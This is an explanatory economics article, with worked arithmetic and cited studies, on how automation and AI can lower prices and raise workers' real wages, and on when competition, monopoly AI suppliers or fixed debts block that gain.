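# Falling prices and real wages: how automation can raise what workers can buy

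## Money wages, prices and purchasing power

Automation is the use of machines, including software, to do work that people used to do. It affects workers' living standards by changing both what employers pay for an hour of work and what goods and services cost. Firms install machines mostly to cut their costs. When lower costs lead to lower prices, workers can sometimes buy more even if their money wages stay the same or fall. Economists have argued about whether prices fall far enough for this to happen since David Ricardo's time, in the early nineteenth century.

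### Pay in money and pay in goods

The money wage, or nominal wage, is pay measured in currency. In October 2026 it averaged $38.00 an hour on American private payrolls outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026). That figure alone does not show how well workers live. American factory workers earned just under 15 cents an hour in 1897, and their standard of living depended on what 15 cents could buy.

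A price index measures how much prices have changed overall. Statisticians draw up a basket, a list of the goods and services people buy and how much of each, and work out what it costs at two dates. The index is the later cost divided by the earlier one. A basket that cost $400 last year and $420 now gives an index of 1.05, or 105 if statisticians set the starting level at 100, as they usually do. Goods that take up more of people's spending count for more. *At What Price?* (2002), the National Research Council's review of the American consumer price index, notes that nobody would need a basket if all prices changed at the same rate, because any one price could then stand in for the rest. Many countries began publishing these indexes so that wage increases could follow workers' living costs, according to the IMF's *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development*, a guide for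 national statisticians.

The real wage, or purchasing power, is the amount of goods and services that an hour's pay buys:

real wage = money wage ÷ price index

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does this division every month. Its consumer price index stood at 337.476 in October 2026, with average prices in 1982–1984 set at 100. Dividing that month's hourly pay of $38.00 by 3.37476 gives $11.26, so an hour's pay bought about as much as $11.26 did in the early 1980s.

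The change in the real wage is likewise the change in pay divided by the change in prices. Over the year to September 2026, average hourly pay rose 3.2 percent and prices rose 3.7 percent. Since 1.032 ÷ 1.037 is about 0.995, an hour's work bought about half a percent less. In June 2026 alone, pay rose 0.3 percent while prices fell 0.4 percent, and the real wage rose 0.8 percent (the rounded figures give 0.7), according to the June release in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026) series. Slightly more than half of that gain came from lower prices and would not have shown up on payslips. One month's fall in prices is not evidence about automation, but the calculation is the same whatever made prices fall.

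Average wages can also mislead, especially where machines are replacing people. The Bureau warns that its averages move when employment shifts between high-wage and low-wage industries. Suppose five workers earn $20 an hour and five earn $40, for an average of $30. If a machine replaces three of the $20 workers, the average among those who still have jobs rises to about $34, even though nobody got a raise.

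### A pay cut that buys more

Take a worker whose pay falls from $50,000 a year to $40,000 while every price halves. The money wage is 0.8 times its old level and the price index is 0.5 times its old level, so the real wage is

0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6

times its old level. The worker took a 20 percent pay cut and can buy 60 percent more. Loaves of bread make the point without any index: at $5 a loaf the old salary bought 10,000 loaves, and at $2.50 the new one buys 16,000. Pay would have had to drop all the way to $25,000 before the worker was back where things started.

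A worker whose pay falls 20 percent while prices fall 50 percent can buy 60 percent more, because 0.8 divided by 0.5 is 1.6. Subtracting the percentages instead gives a gain of only 30 percent. Subtraction is nearly right for small changes like the monthly figures above, which is probably why people still use it, but it is far off for large changes, and the changes people expect from advanced automation are often large.

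Intuition is least reliable for price cuts close to 100 percent. If all prices fall by 90 percent, goods cost a tenth of what they did, so the same money buys 10 times as much. If prices fall by 99 percent, it buys 100 times as much. In general, when prices fall by a fraction *d*, the same money buys 1 ÷ (1 − *d*) times as much.

| Fall in all prices | What the old money wage buys | What half the old money wage buys |
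|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.11 times as much | 0.56 times as much |
| 50 percent | 2 times | the same |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 5 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 50 times |
| 99.9 percent | 1,000 times | 500 times |

If money wages stay the same, a 90 percent fall in prices multiplies purchasing power by ten. Going from a 90 to a 99 percent fall multiplies it by ten again, because a price that falls by 90 percent twice has fallen by 99 percent in all. A 90 percent pay cut exactly cancels a 90 percent fall in prices, but a worker whose pay falls by 90 percent while prices fall by 99 percent can buy ten times as much as before.

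All of this assumes that every price falls by the same proportion. A 99 percent cut in the price of one item helps a worker far less if most of their spending goes on other things. Some payments, such as a mortgage fixed in dollars, do not fall with prices. If $15,000 of the $50,000 salary went on such a mortgage, the other $35,000 of spending would now cost $17,500. The worker on $40,000 would then need $32,500 to cover the mortgage and the same purchases, leaving $7,500 to spare. If all $50,000 of spending had halved in price, the worker would have $15,000 to spare.

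### Prices in hours of work

Dividing the price of a thing by the hourly money wage gives the time someone has to work to buy it. This is a simpler and more direct way to see changes in purchasing power than building a price index. Adam Smith had the idea in 1776, when he called the real price of a thing "the toil and trouble of acquiring it" in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations*.

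*Time Well Spent* (1997), an essay by W. Michael Cox and Richard Alm in the annual report of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, converts a century of American prices into hours of work. A pair of stockings cost 25 cents in 1897, which took 1 hour 41 minutes to earn at the factory wage of 14.8 cents an hour. In 1997 a better pair took about 18 minutes. The price of a three-pound chicken rose from $1.23 in 1919 to $3.15 in 1997, but the work needed to buy one fell from 2 hours 37 minutes to 14 minutes, so an hour of work came to buy about eleven times as much chicken. For colour televisions, both the price and the working time fell, from $1,000 and 562 hours in 1954 to $299 and 23 hours in 1997.

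Chicken became more affordable only because pay rose faster than its price, while televisions became more affordable because their price fell and pay rose. The hours figure measures both gains in the same way, because the currency cancels out when dollars per chicken are divided by dollars per hour, leaving hours per chicken. If a government removed a zero from every price and wage, prices in hours would not change.

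The *American Abundance Index* from Human Progress, a project of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the method to a whole basket. Its "time price" is the consumer price index divided by an index of hourly earnings, which is the inverse of the real wage. For the worker on $40,000, the time price is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, so a basket that used to take eight hours to earn now takes five.

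Dividing a price by an hourly wage to find how long someone must work to buy a product assumes that the person has paid work. The Dallas Fed essay used the average wage of production workers in manufacturing, $13.18 an hour in 1997, so someone earning half that wage had to work twice as long to buy the same television. Workers who have lost their jobs to machines have, for the moment, no hourly wage to use in the calculation. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), an essay that is on the whole hopeful about falling prices, acknowledges that people still need an income to buy things, however cheap they get.

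### The old-basket test

A worker is better off than last year if this year's pay would cover last year's purchases at this year's prices, with money left over. This can be checked for an individual worker without a price index.

Suppose a worker earning $50,000 spends half of it on 5,000 manufactured items at $5 each and half on 500 hours of services, such as child care and repairs, at $50 an hour. Automation then cuts the price of the items to $1, while the price of services rises to $60 an hour and the worker's pay falls to $40,000. The same purchases now cost $35,000, $5,000 for the items and $30,000 for the services. The worker can buy everything they bought before and have $5,000 left, so they are better off, even though their pay fell and half of their old budget went on services, which now cost more. If they choose a different mix, it is presumably because they prefer it. This comparison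 assumes that working hours and the quality of the goods have not changed.

If every price falls relative to pay, a worker's pay buys more of any basket of goods and services. Economists can still disagree about the size of the gain, because it depends on the basket, but they will find a gain whichever basket they use.

### When prices move in different directions

Prices rarely move together like that. *The Simon Abundance Index 2026* (Human Progress, 2026) reports that, measured in hours of work, 27 of 50 basic commodities became cheaper in 2025 and 23 became more expensive. An hour's work bought 65.6 percent more oranges than the year before and 36.3 percent less coconut oil. Over longer periods the gaps become very wide. The Dallas Fed essay, though positive about nearly everything else, found that the work time needed to pay for tuition and fees at American public colleges had doubled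 since the mid-1970s.

A relative price is the price of one thing measured in another. A woman's haircut cost 25 cents in 1920, when a chicken probably cost close to its 1919 price of $1.23, so a haircut was worth about a fifth of a chicken. In 1997 the haircut cost $10 and the chicken $3.15, so a haircut was worth more than three chickens. The work needed to pay for a haircut rose from 27 minutes in 1920 to 63 in 1950, then fell to 46 in 1997. An hour's pay therefore bought more chicken in 1997 than in 1920, but fewer haircuts.

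It also means that there may be no single figure for the real wage. Suppose the worker who bought 5,000 items and 500 hours of services now faces a service price of $80 an hour instead of $60, while items still cost $1 and pay is still $40,000. The old basket now costs $45,000, so the worker fails the test. That does not prove a loss, because the worker can switch towards what has become cheap. For example, the worker could spend the $40,000 on 8,000 items and 400 hours of services. At the old prices this basket would have cost $60,000, far more than the old salary.

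There are two ways to measure the change in prices. The old basket went from $50,000 to $45,000, an index of 0.9, so the real wage is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, a fall of 11 percent. The new basket went from $60,000 to $40,000, an index of two thirds, so the real wage is 0.8 ÷ 0.667, a rise of 20 percent. Both calculations are correct. Erwin Diewert, a Canadian economist who specialises in index numbers, calls the two kinds of index "equally plausible" in a chapter of *Consumer Price Index Theory* (2021). He opens the chapter with the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1888 remark that "There are as many kinds of average as there are purposes", and goes on to average the two indexes, which is one of several possible solutions.

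Workers also buy different baskets. Suppose a second worker takes the same pay cut and faces the same new prices, with services at $80, but used to buy 9,000 items and 100 hours of services. That basket also cost $50,000 and now costs $17,000, which leaves $23,000 to spare. The National Research Council makes the same point about fuel, noting that a rise in energy prices affects people who commute long distances but not those who walk to work. A national index describes the country's combined purchases, and few households buy in those proportions.

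The real wage is the money wage divided by the price index, and automation can lower both, since a machine that makes a product cheaper may also do work that somebody was paid for. When both fall, the real wage rises only if prices fall by a larger percentage than the money wage.

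## How lower production costs become lower prices

A firm buys a machine because the machine does some job for less than the firm pays people to do it. At first the firm keeps the saving. Buyers benefit only if something makes the firm cut its price, usually competition from another firm with the same machine.

### Why firms cut their prices

A hypothetical product sells for $10. Packing it costs $4 in labour, and everything else, including a normal return for the owners, costs $6. Many firms make the product, so its price stays close to what it costs to make. Then a machine comes on the market that packs it for $0.40 a unit, including purchase and running costs.

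Suppose a product sells for $10 and costs $10 to make when workers pack it by hand, but $6.40 when a machine does. The first firm to install the machine could keep charging $10 and earn an extra $3.60 per sale, but at $9.50 it takes customers from its rivals and still earns $3.10 more per sale than before. The rivals then have to automate or lose their customers. Once a second firm has the machine, it can charge $9 and the first can respond with $8.50. Further cuts are worth making until the price reaches $6.40, below which a firm loses money on every sale. Firms that still pack by hand cannot stay in business at that price.

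In a March 2026 AI Frontiers essay on automation and workers, the economist Benjamin Jones describes the same process, in which businesses look for the cheapest method and buyers look for the lowest price. He adds that a business may pick the wrong method for a while, but businesses that pick well can then undercut it. This doesn't require firms to be generous. Every firm in the example would rather have kept the $3.60, and the first one did keep most of it until the others caught up, which is why it went first.

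### Only the automated step gets cheaper

The machine cut the cost of packing by 90 percent, but the price of the product fell by only 36 percent, because packing was 40 percent of the cost:

fall in price = the step's share of cost × the fraction of the step's cost saved = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

Even free packing would lower the price only to $6. A better machine that packs for $0.04, a tenth of the first machine's packing cost, would lower the price from $6.40 to $6.04. The first machine saves $3.60 and the better one only another 36 cents, so buyers don't get the tenfold gains that come when every price falls.

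Jones uses corn as an example. With combine harvesters and other machines, American farms now sell corn for about 10 cents a pound, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. If corn became free and shoppers got the whole saving, the bag would cost $3.90, or 2.5 percent less. Jones says other corn products, such as cornflakes and corn syrup, cost at least 20 times as much as corn, so free corn would lower their prices by at most 5 percent. The other $3.90 of the chips' price mostly pays for transport, storage, processing, packaging and the shop, not a large markup. A 10 percent saving on those steps would lower the price by 39 cents, almost four times as much as free corn.

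So a forecast that AI will make some task nearly free is little help in predicting prices unless one knows the task's share of a product's cost. That share can be larger than it looks, because suppliers' costs can include the same task. Suppose that $0.60 of the $6 in the packing example pays for packing labour at the firms that supply the materials. If they buy the same machine and compete just as hard, that $0.60 becomes $0.06, and the final price falls to $5.86 instead of $6.40. A technology that many industries can use, as AI seems to be, can cut costs at several points in the supply chain.

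### When buyers do not get the saving

Pass-through is the part of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. In the packing example it was complete, since the price fell by the full $3.60 saved. That required competition both among the firms that make the product and among the suppliers of the machine. If either is missing, the price may hardly move.

| Situation | What packing costs the firm | Price | Where the saving goes |
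|---|---|---|---|
| Many firms use the machine, and several suppliers sell it | $0.40 | $6.40 | Buyers get $3.60 |
| Only one firm has the machine | $0.40 | $9.90 | The firm gets $3.50, buyers get $0.10 |
| Many firms use the machine, but only one supplier sells it | $3.90 | $9.90 | The supplier gets $3.50, buyers get $0.10 |
| Many firms and suppliers, but the machine really costs $3.90 to provide | $3.90 | $9.90 | Buyers get $0.10, and nobody gets more |

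If only one firm has the machine, it only needs to undercut the $10 that its rivals must charge. It may charge $9.90, or less if a lower price brings in enough new customers. A seller with no rivals usually cuts its price somewhat when its costs fall, because each extra sale has become more profitable. In the simplest textbook case, where every dollar off the price attracts the same number of extra buyers, the seller passes on exactly half of the saving.

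The sole supplier is the more troubling case for AI. It can charge every firm $3.90 for something that costs $0.40 to provide, because the firms' alternative is to pay people $4. The packers still lose their jobs, but competition among the firms cannot push the price below $9.90, because each firm has to pay the $3.90.

The price in the last row is also $9.90, but here the machine is only slightly cheaper than people, so there is little saving to share. Jones warns about this case, in which workers lose jobs and goods such as food get hardly any cheaper. He thinks AI will usually beat people by a wide margin at the tasks it can do, since computers are fast and their electricity costs much less than wages. But his argument is about what AI costs to run, not what its supplier charges. Even if a machine is ten times cheaper than people, a sole supplier can charge nearly as much for it as people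 cost, leaving buyers with only a small saving.

### A country that imports its AI

In their National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) chapter *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton (2025) model this problem by treating AI as an input that a country buys from abroad, either from a competitive industry or from a monopolist. Firms in one sector can use AI to replace their unskilled workers. The other sector cannot use AI and has to absorb the people who lose their jobs, paying them less as it takes in more of them.

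The monopolist can charge a fee for each unit of use and a fixed fee for access. The usage fee adds to the cost of every item, and firms pass it on to buyers. The access fee makes doing business more expensive, so fewer firms enter and buyers have less to choose from, which also raises the cost of living in the model. If a government caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other.

The monopolist's fees are limited because firms must still find AI worth buying. Without an access fee, the monopolist can charge at most roughly the cost of the labour that AI replaces, and it charges that much unless high fees would shrink the country's income too much. This is the $3.90 case, but with wages that can change. When displaced workers crowd into other jobs, their pay falls, so human labour becomes cheaper and the monopolist has to charge less than that new, lower cost. Suppose packers' pay falls by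 a quarter. Packing by hand would now cost $3, so the monopolist can charge just under $3, and the product sells for about $9. Buyers save a dollar, but the pay cut would have saved them the same amount without any machine.

Athey and Scott Morton find that even when AI is cheap, the real wage of displaced unskilled workers typically falls, although the country as a whole usually gains. Skilled workers may gain if using AI still requires them, but may lose if it requires very few of them. If the AI supplier then raises its price, real wages typically fall for both groups. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm" for the displaced workers, who lose when AI arrives and again when its price rises.

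The second loss occurs because firms in the model adopt AI either fully or not at all, so a moderate rise in its price makes goods more expensive without bringing back any jobs. This is surprising, since a higher price might be expected to lead some firms to rehire the workers AI replaced. Unskilled workers may lose less, or even gain, if the sector that takes in displaced workers cannot easily swap skilled for unskilled labour. The result also depends on the AI supplier's profits leaving the country. That fits an importer of AI better than the United States, though the authors argue that it can also approximate a country where profits reach few people. The chapter is theoretical and does not estimate the size of these effects in a real economy.

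A supplier probably could not keep charging just under the cost of labour for long if others can soon offer the same thing. Anyone can download an open model, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best ones that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced systems by a year or less. A company that charged $3.90 for a $0.40 service would have about a year before customers could do the work on their own computers. But customers have to switch, and few had done so by the middle of 2026. In a March poll, fewer than 6 percent of consumers who use AI used open models, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), although open models were gaining ground quickly on platforms that serve heavy users. Athey and Scott Morton point out that a supplier can have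 market power without the best model, for example by controlling advanced chips, essential data, or the operating systems and office software through which people reach AI.

### What happened to prices when factories automated

Economists have studied jobs and wages far more than prices. *Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022) reviews 127 studies of technology and employment published between 1988 and 2021. It lists lower consumer prices among the ways technology can raise real incomes, and notes that weak competition can prevent this. Its tally is little help on prices, though, because they also counted studies that found only higher productivity as support for a rise in real incomes.

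*Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, studied the effects of industrial robots on industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Industries that buy robots may differ from others in many ways, so the study compared industries by how much of their work was suited to robots. It found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour, or roughly 5 percent over the whole period, and lowered the prices producers charged. Those prices are one step removed from the prices shoppers pay.

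In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (2020), Philippe Aghion, Céline Antonin and colleagues studied both consumer prices and profits in French manufacturing between 1994 and 2015. They tracked firms before and after large investments in automation. They also used changes among foreign suppliers of industrial equipment, which made automation more attractive to some French firms than to others for reasons unrelated to how those firms were doing. When automation rose by 10 percent, prices fell by about 0.5 percent, sales rose by 3.7 percent and profits rose by 7.8 percent.

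The profit and price percentages can't be compared directly because they apply to different amounts. If a firm has sales of $100 and profits of $10, a 0.5 percent price cut saves its customers 50 cents, and a 7.8 percent rise in profits gives its owners 78 cents, some of it from extra sales. On those assumed figures, buyers and owners both got a substantial part of the gain. This partial pass-through seems a better guide to a typical industry than either $6.40 or $9.90.

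### AI and prices up to late 2026

The price of AI has fallen very fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today will cost about 8 cents next year. Estimates vary a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another, and a second study that found falls of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, depending on how capable a model the user needs. Even the slowest of these rates cuts the price by more than two thirds in a year. These falls suggest that suppliers have not been able to hold the price of an existing ability just below the cost of labour.

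It is harder to establish whether firms that use AI charge their own customers less. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, used the American national accounts to compare 61 private industries. They classed the quarter of industries with the heaviest reported AI use as AI-intensive, and checked whether prices in those industries departed from their earlier trend in 2022 and 2023. Prices in the AI-intensive industries rose about 2 percent a year more slowly than in the rest. Labour's share of costs also fell more in those industries, and wages and materials added less to prices, as one would expect if AI were saving on labour and materials.

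Highfill and Samuels, of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, do not claim that AI was the cause, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Inflation was unusually high and uneven in 2022 and 2023, so industries could differ by two points for many reasons. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, near the middle of the period. Highfill and Samuels got broadly similar results when they classified industries by their AI use in 2018, years before ChatGPT. They take this as a sign that the result is robust, but it could equally mean that early adopters of new technology differ from other industries in some lasting way that has little to do with recent AI.

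Meanwhile, Carollo and colleagues find that the data-centre inputs AI companies buy, such as memory chips, have become more expensive, as has software, and that these increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation. They find only small effects of AI on productivity so far. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun 2026), a Richmond Fed commentary, reports that producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components were 26 percent higher in April 2026 than a year before, the largest rise since records began in the 1980s. Consumer prices for software and accessories were up 14.5 percent in May, and that small category alone added more than 0.15 percentage points to annual inflation.

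Part of the rise in software prices is probably a measurement error. Prices had fallen about 5 percent a year for 25 years, then rose about 20 percent in the four months from November 2025 to March 2026, an annual rate of 73 percent. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) traces some of this rise to flash drives. Their retail prices had gone up about 70 percent, largely because data centres need the same kind of memory chip, and the software price index includes them even though the spending category it feeds into does not. The index also makes no explicit allowance for AI features, so a program that costs more because it now does more can be counted as the same program at a higher price. In one of the paper's scenarios, correcting for both problems removes well over half of the increase.

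That would still leave some real inflation, and shoppers pay more for flash drives however they are classified. Electricity cost American consumers 4.6 percent more in March 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of data centres, according to Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation* (2026). In the same article, David Kelly, a strategist at JPMorgan's asset management arm, thought it unlikely that most companies had saved much with the newest AI models yet, and even less likely that they had passed savings on to consumers. In August, the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) described AI disinflation, a slowdown in price rises due to AI, as "possible, not yet evident". By November, Bowman, a Federal Reserve official, was blaming AI for about a quarter of America's excess inflation, according to Ehsan's *Fed’s Bowman Says AI Now Drives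 About a Quarter of America’s Excess Inflation* (2026).

### How AI can get cheaper while it raises prices

The cost of AI can fall 13-fold in a year despite a record rise in chip prices because the two figures measure the prices of different things. Epoch AI estimates the price of a fixed amount of finished work, such as answering a test question, while the Fed's economists track the price of the hardware and electricity used to do it. Better algorithms let the same chip do more work, and Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements make models three times more efficient each year. If chip time became 26 percent more expensive while each chip did three times as much work, a task would cost 1.26 ÷ 3 = 0.42 of what it did before, a fall of 58 percent.

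Cheaper AI does not reduce the demand for chips if people use much more of it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, a leading AI company, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Chip factories take years to build. In the meantime, laptop and phone makers have to compete with data centres for memory, and they pass some of the extra cost on to their customers, who may never use AI. Goldman Sachs analysts forecast that computers and phones other than Apple's would cost about 10 percent more this year (Fortune, 2026).

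The corn arithmetic also explains why households have not noticed the falling price of AI. If AI makes up 1 percent of a company's costs, a 92 percent fall in the price of AI lets the company cut its own prices by less than 1 percent. Larger savings have to come from the work that AI takes over, as with the packing machine. Firms need time to reorganise that work, but they are already spending on data centres. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates* that a new technology can reduce inflation by cutting production costs, but can also raise prices through the investment boom that comes with it.

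The two effects may not last equally long. Chip prices can fall once factories catch up with demand, but a firm that has found a cheaper way to do a job does not usually go back to the expensive one. O'Trakoun therefore expects that AI could start to lower inflation if the investment raises productivity. That would require firms to use AI for work that makes up a large part of their costs, and in mid-2026 Carollo and colleagues found that most firms were using it lightly or not at all.

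## A job worth 100 times more, or everything else 99 percent cheaper

Automation makes a product cheaper compared with other things, but its price in dollars doesn't have to fall. If wages in dollars rise enough, a loaf of bread can cost the same as before and still take far less work to buy. An imaginary economy with only two products shows how workers can get the same gain from higher pay, lower prices, or prices that fall more than their pay does.

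### Haircuts and bread

In this economy an hour of work makes either one haircut or 10 loaves of bread, and labour is the only cost. Everyone earns $20 an hour, so a haircut costs $20 and a loaf costs $2. Then bakers get better ovens and make 1,000 loaves an hour, 100 times as many as before. Barbers still give one haircut an hour. The table shows three of the many ways pay and prices could settle.

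| | Hourly wage | Haircut | Loaf | An hour's pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new ovens | $20 | $20 | $2 | 10 loaves or 1 haircut |
| After, if a loaf still costs $2 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2 | 1,000 loaves or 1 haircut |
| After, if the wage is still $20 | $20 | $20 | $0.02 | 1,000 loaves or 1 haircut |
| After, if the wage falls to $10 | $10 | $10 | $0.01 | 1,000 loaves or 1 haircut |

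With the new ovens, a barber can buy the same things whether the wage is $10 or $2,000 an hour. A haircut costs an hour's pay either way, because a barber gives one an hour. A loaf costs a thousandth of an hour's pay, which is one cent at the lower wage and $2 at the higher one.

Prices are stated in units of some good, which economists call the yardstick good, or numeraire. Its own price never changes because it is always worth one of itself. Suppose an hour of a barber's work, which produces one haircut, used to be worth 10 loaves of bread and is now worth 1,000. If people count in loaves, the barber can truthfully say "my job is worth 100 times more". If they count in haircuts, or in hours of the barber's work, the job is worth what it always was, and a loaf has gone from a tenth of a haircut to a thousandth. Bread is the only other thing on sale in this example, so the barber can just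 as truthfully say "everything else costs 99 percent less". Both remarks describe the same change in a relative price, from 10 loaves per haircut to 1,000.

The dollar is an awkward measure because its value can change. If a loaf still costs $2, a dollar buys as much bread as before but only a hundredth as much of a barber's time. If the barber's wage falls to $10 instead, a dollar buys more of both.

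Inflation statistics would look wildly different in the three cases. Take a worker who used to spend half of each $20 on bread and half on haircuts, which comes to five loaves and half a haircut. That basket now costs $1,010 if a loaf stays at $2, $10.10 if the wage stays at $20, and $5.05 if the wage falls to $10. Newspapers would report inflation of 4,950 percent in one case and price falls of about 50 and 75 percent in the others. Dividing the change in the wage by the change in the index gives a real wage 1.98 times its old level every time. (Half of the old budget went on haircuts, so the gain is far smaller than a hundredfold.)

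### Why the barber's pay keeps up

Barbers can buy 100 times as much bread even though they have not become any faster. If a loaf still sells for $2, a bakery earns $2,000 from each hour of work and has to pay about that much because other bakeries are competing for staff. Barbers on $20 an hour leave to become bakers, and the shortage raises the price of a haircut until cutting hair pays as well as baking. If the price of bread falls to 2 cents instead, barbers keep their jobs and their $20 wage but can still buy 100 times as much bread.

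This is the Baumol effect, the rise in the relative price of work whose productivity stays flat while productivity elsewhere grows. Economists William Baumol and William Bowen described it in the 1960s, using musicians as their example. Four players need as long to perform a Schubert quartet as they did in the nineteenth century, but musicians' real wages have risen a lot because few people would play for nineteenth-century pay when other jobs offer more. The haircut that was worth a fifth of a chicken in 1920 and more than three chickens in 1997 fits the same pattern.

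In *Less Than Zero* (first published in 1997), Selgin (2016) quotes the economist Arthur Okun on why pay moves together across industries. Okun wrote that workers in industries with slow productivity growth "will quit in droves" if their raises keep lagging behind, and that fast-growing industries do not need to offer unusual raises to keep their staff. Differences in productivity therefore affect relative prices much more than relative wages. In American data for 1948 to 2001, the economist William Nordhaus found that prices grew almost one percentage point faster in industries whose productivity grew one percentage point more slowly.

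When a haircut rises from $20 to $2,000 in step with wages, a worker can still buy one with an hour's pay. An economy with better ovens can produce every haircut it produced before and far more bread, so "cost disease", a common name for the Baumol effect, is misleading. The people who lose are those whose money income does not rise with everyone else's. A pensioner with a fixed $20 a day could once buy a haircut with one day's income and would now have to save for 100 days.

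### Moore's law in reverse

The price of computation has fallen like the price of the bread. Moore's law began as an observation about how many transistors fit on a chip, but people often restate it to say that the cost of a calculation halves every 18 months. At that pace, the cost halves nearly seven times in ten years, a drop of about 99 percent.

In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, stated the rule in reverse. In what he called the pessimistic framing, "every 18 months, the value of computation halves", because people run out of good uses for it that quickly.

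The lower value of the last unit sold is the same price fall seen from the buyer's side. A market price has to match both the cost of supplying one more unit and what a buyer will pay for the least valuable unit sold. Chip makers can sell vastly more transistors only if people find uses for them, and later uses, such as greeting cards that play music, are worth less than earlier ones, such as launching rockets. The baker's bread could be described in the same gloomy way, since each loaf is now worth a hundredth of what it was.

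Trammell's version is more than a joke because it makes the price depend on demand as well as engineering. Patel cites work by the economist Chad Jones showing that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen even though the number of transistors has multiplied enormously. So the price has fallen faster than the quantity has grown. New uses can push the price back up. Patel notes that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more now than it did three years ago, although better chips have come out since. AI models have become more useful, so an hour on the same chip is worth more to renters.

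### What the equivalence assumes

The three outcomes in the haircut table are equally good for workers only under certain conditions:

- Workers can change jobs, so that baking and cutting hair keep paying the same.
- Customers still want haircuts from barbers.
- Nobody owes, or is owed, large sums fixed in dollars.
- Pay and prices can move down as well as up.

Okun's reasoning depends on people changing jobs. Over decades this seems a safe assumption, because young people choose trades that pay well. Over a few years it is less safe, and bakers replaced by the ovens may have to accept much lower pay elsewhere.

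### Customers must still want haircuts

As long as some people work as bakers, a haircut has to cost about 1,000 loaves, because at any other price workers would switch to the better-paid trade. Now suppose machines make all the bread without human labour, and bread becomes 100 times as plentiful while the number of haircuts stays the same. Workers can no longer switch between the trades, so the price of a haircut in loaves depends only on how much bread customers will give up for one.

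The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they switch. An elasticity of 2 means that when haircuts become 1 percent dearer in loaves, people buy about 2 percent more loaves per haircut. If the relative price rises by a factor *p*, loaves per haircut rise by *p* to the power of the elasticity. Machines have already multiplied loaves per haircut by 100, so the price has to adjust until people want that much bread:

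rise in the haircut's price in loaves = 100 to the power (1 ÷ elasticity)

| Elasticity of substitution | Haircut's price in loaves rises | A haircut now costs | Haircuts' share of spending, if it was half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 times | 100,000 loaves | 99 percent |
| 1 | 100 times | 1,000 loaves | 50 percent |
| 2 | 10 times | 100 loaves | 9 percent |

"My job is worth 100 times more" is exactly right only when the elasticity is 1. If it is 0.5, people soon have all the bread they want, so they offer a lot of it for a haircut, and barbers receive nearly all the spending. If it is 2, people are happy to have more bread in place of some haircuts. An hour of the barber's work still buys ten times as many loaves as before, but the owners of the bread machines receive 91 percent of what people spend.

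Trammell discusses a case like the top row, with ballerinas in place of barbers. If people quickly get their fill of everything machines make, the value of those goods can fall faster than their quantity rises, and most spending ends up with the ballerinas. He doesn't expect this to happen, and imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia predicting that people would one day have all the yogurt, yurts and horses they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people got richer and found new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. New machine-made goods keep giving customers something else to spend on, which has much the same effect as a higher elasticity, though Trammell adds that it could go either way.

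Imas thinks people may value human work more than this suggests. In one of his experiments, participants offered real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered far more for a print made by a person than for one made by AI. When 500 copies existed, offers for the human-made print dropped a lot, while offers for the AI print hardly changed. Much of the extra money offered for human work therefore depended on the print being unique. An art print is also very different from a haircut or a tax return, and Imas says economists lack the data on consumer demand they need to forecast how spending will shift.

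Perhaps no product is yet made entirely by machines. Trammell points out that labour across the whole supply chain, including the people who make the machines that make the machines, still receives about half the value of American computers and electronics. For now, the amount of labour in a product helps to set its price. If a machine could also cut hair as well as a person for a few cents, the barber's hour would fetch far less than 1,000 loaves, regardless of how much customers valued bread.

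### Debts fixed in dollars

The worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 while prices halved gained 60 percent in real wages, as if prices had stayed the same and pay had risen to $80,000. A fixed mortgage payment of $12,000 a year makes the two outcomes unequal, because the payment does not fall with prices. In another case in the table, pay does not change and prices fall by 37.5 percent, which also raises the real wage by 60 percent.

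| | Pay | Prices compared with before | What the worker can buy after the payment, at old prices | What the lender can buy with the payment, at old prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $50,000 | 1 | $38,000 | $12,000 |
| Pay falls | $40,000 | 0.5 | $56,000 (up 47 percent) | $24,000 (up 100 percent) |
| Pay holds | $50,000 | 0.625 | $60,800 (up 60 percent) | $19,200 (up 60 percent) |
| Pay rises | $80,000 | 1 | $68,000 (up 79 percent) | $12,000 (no change) |

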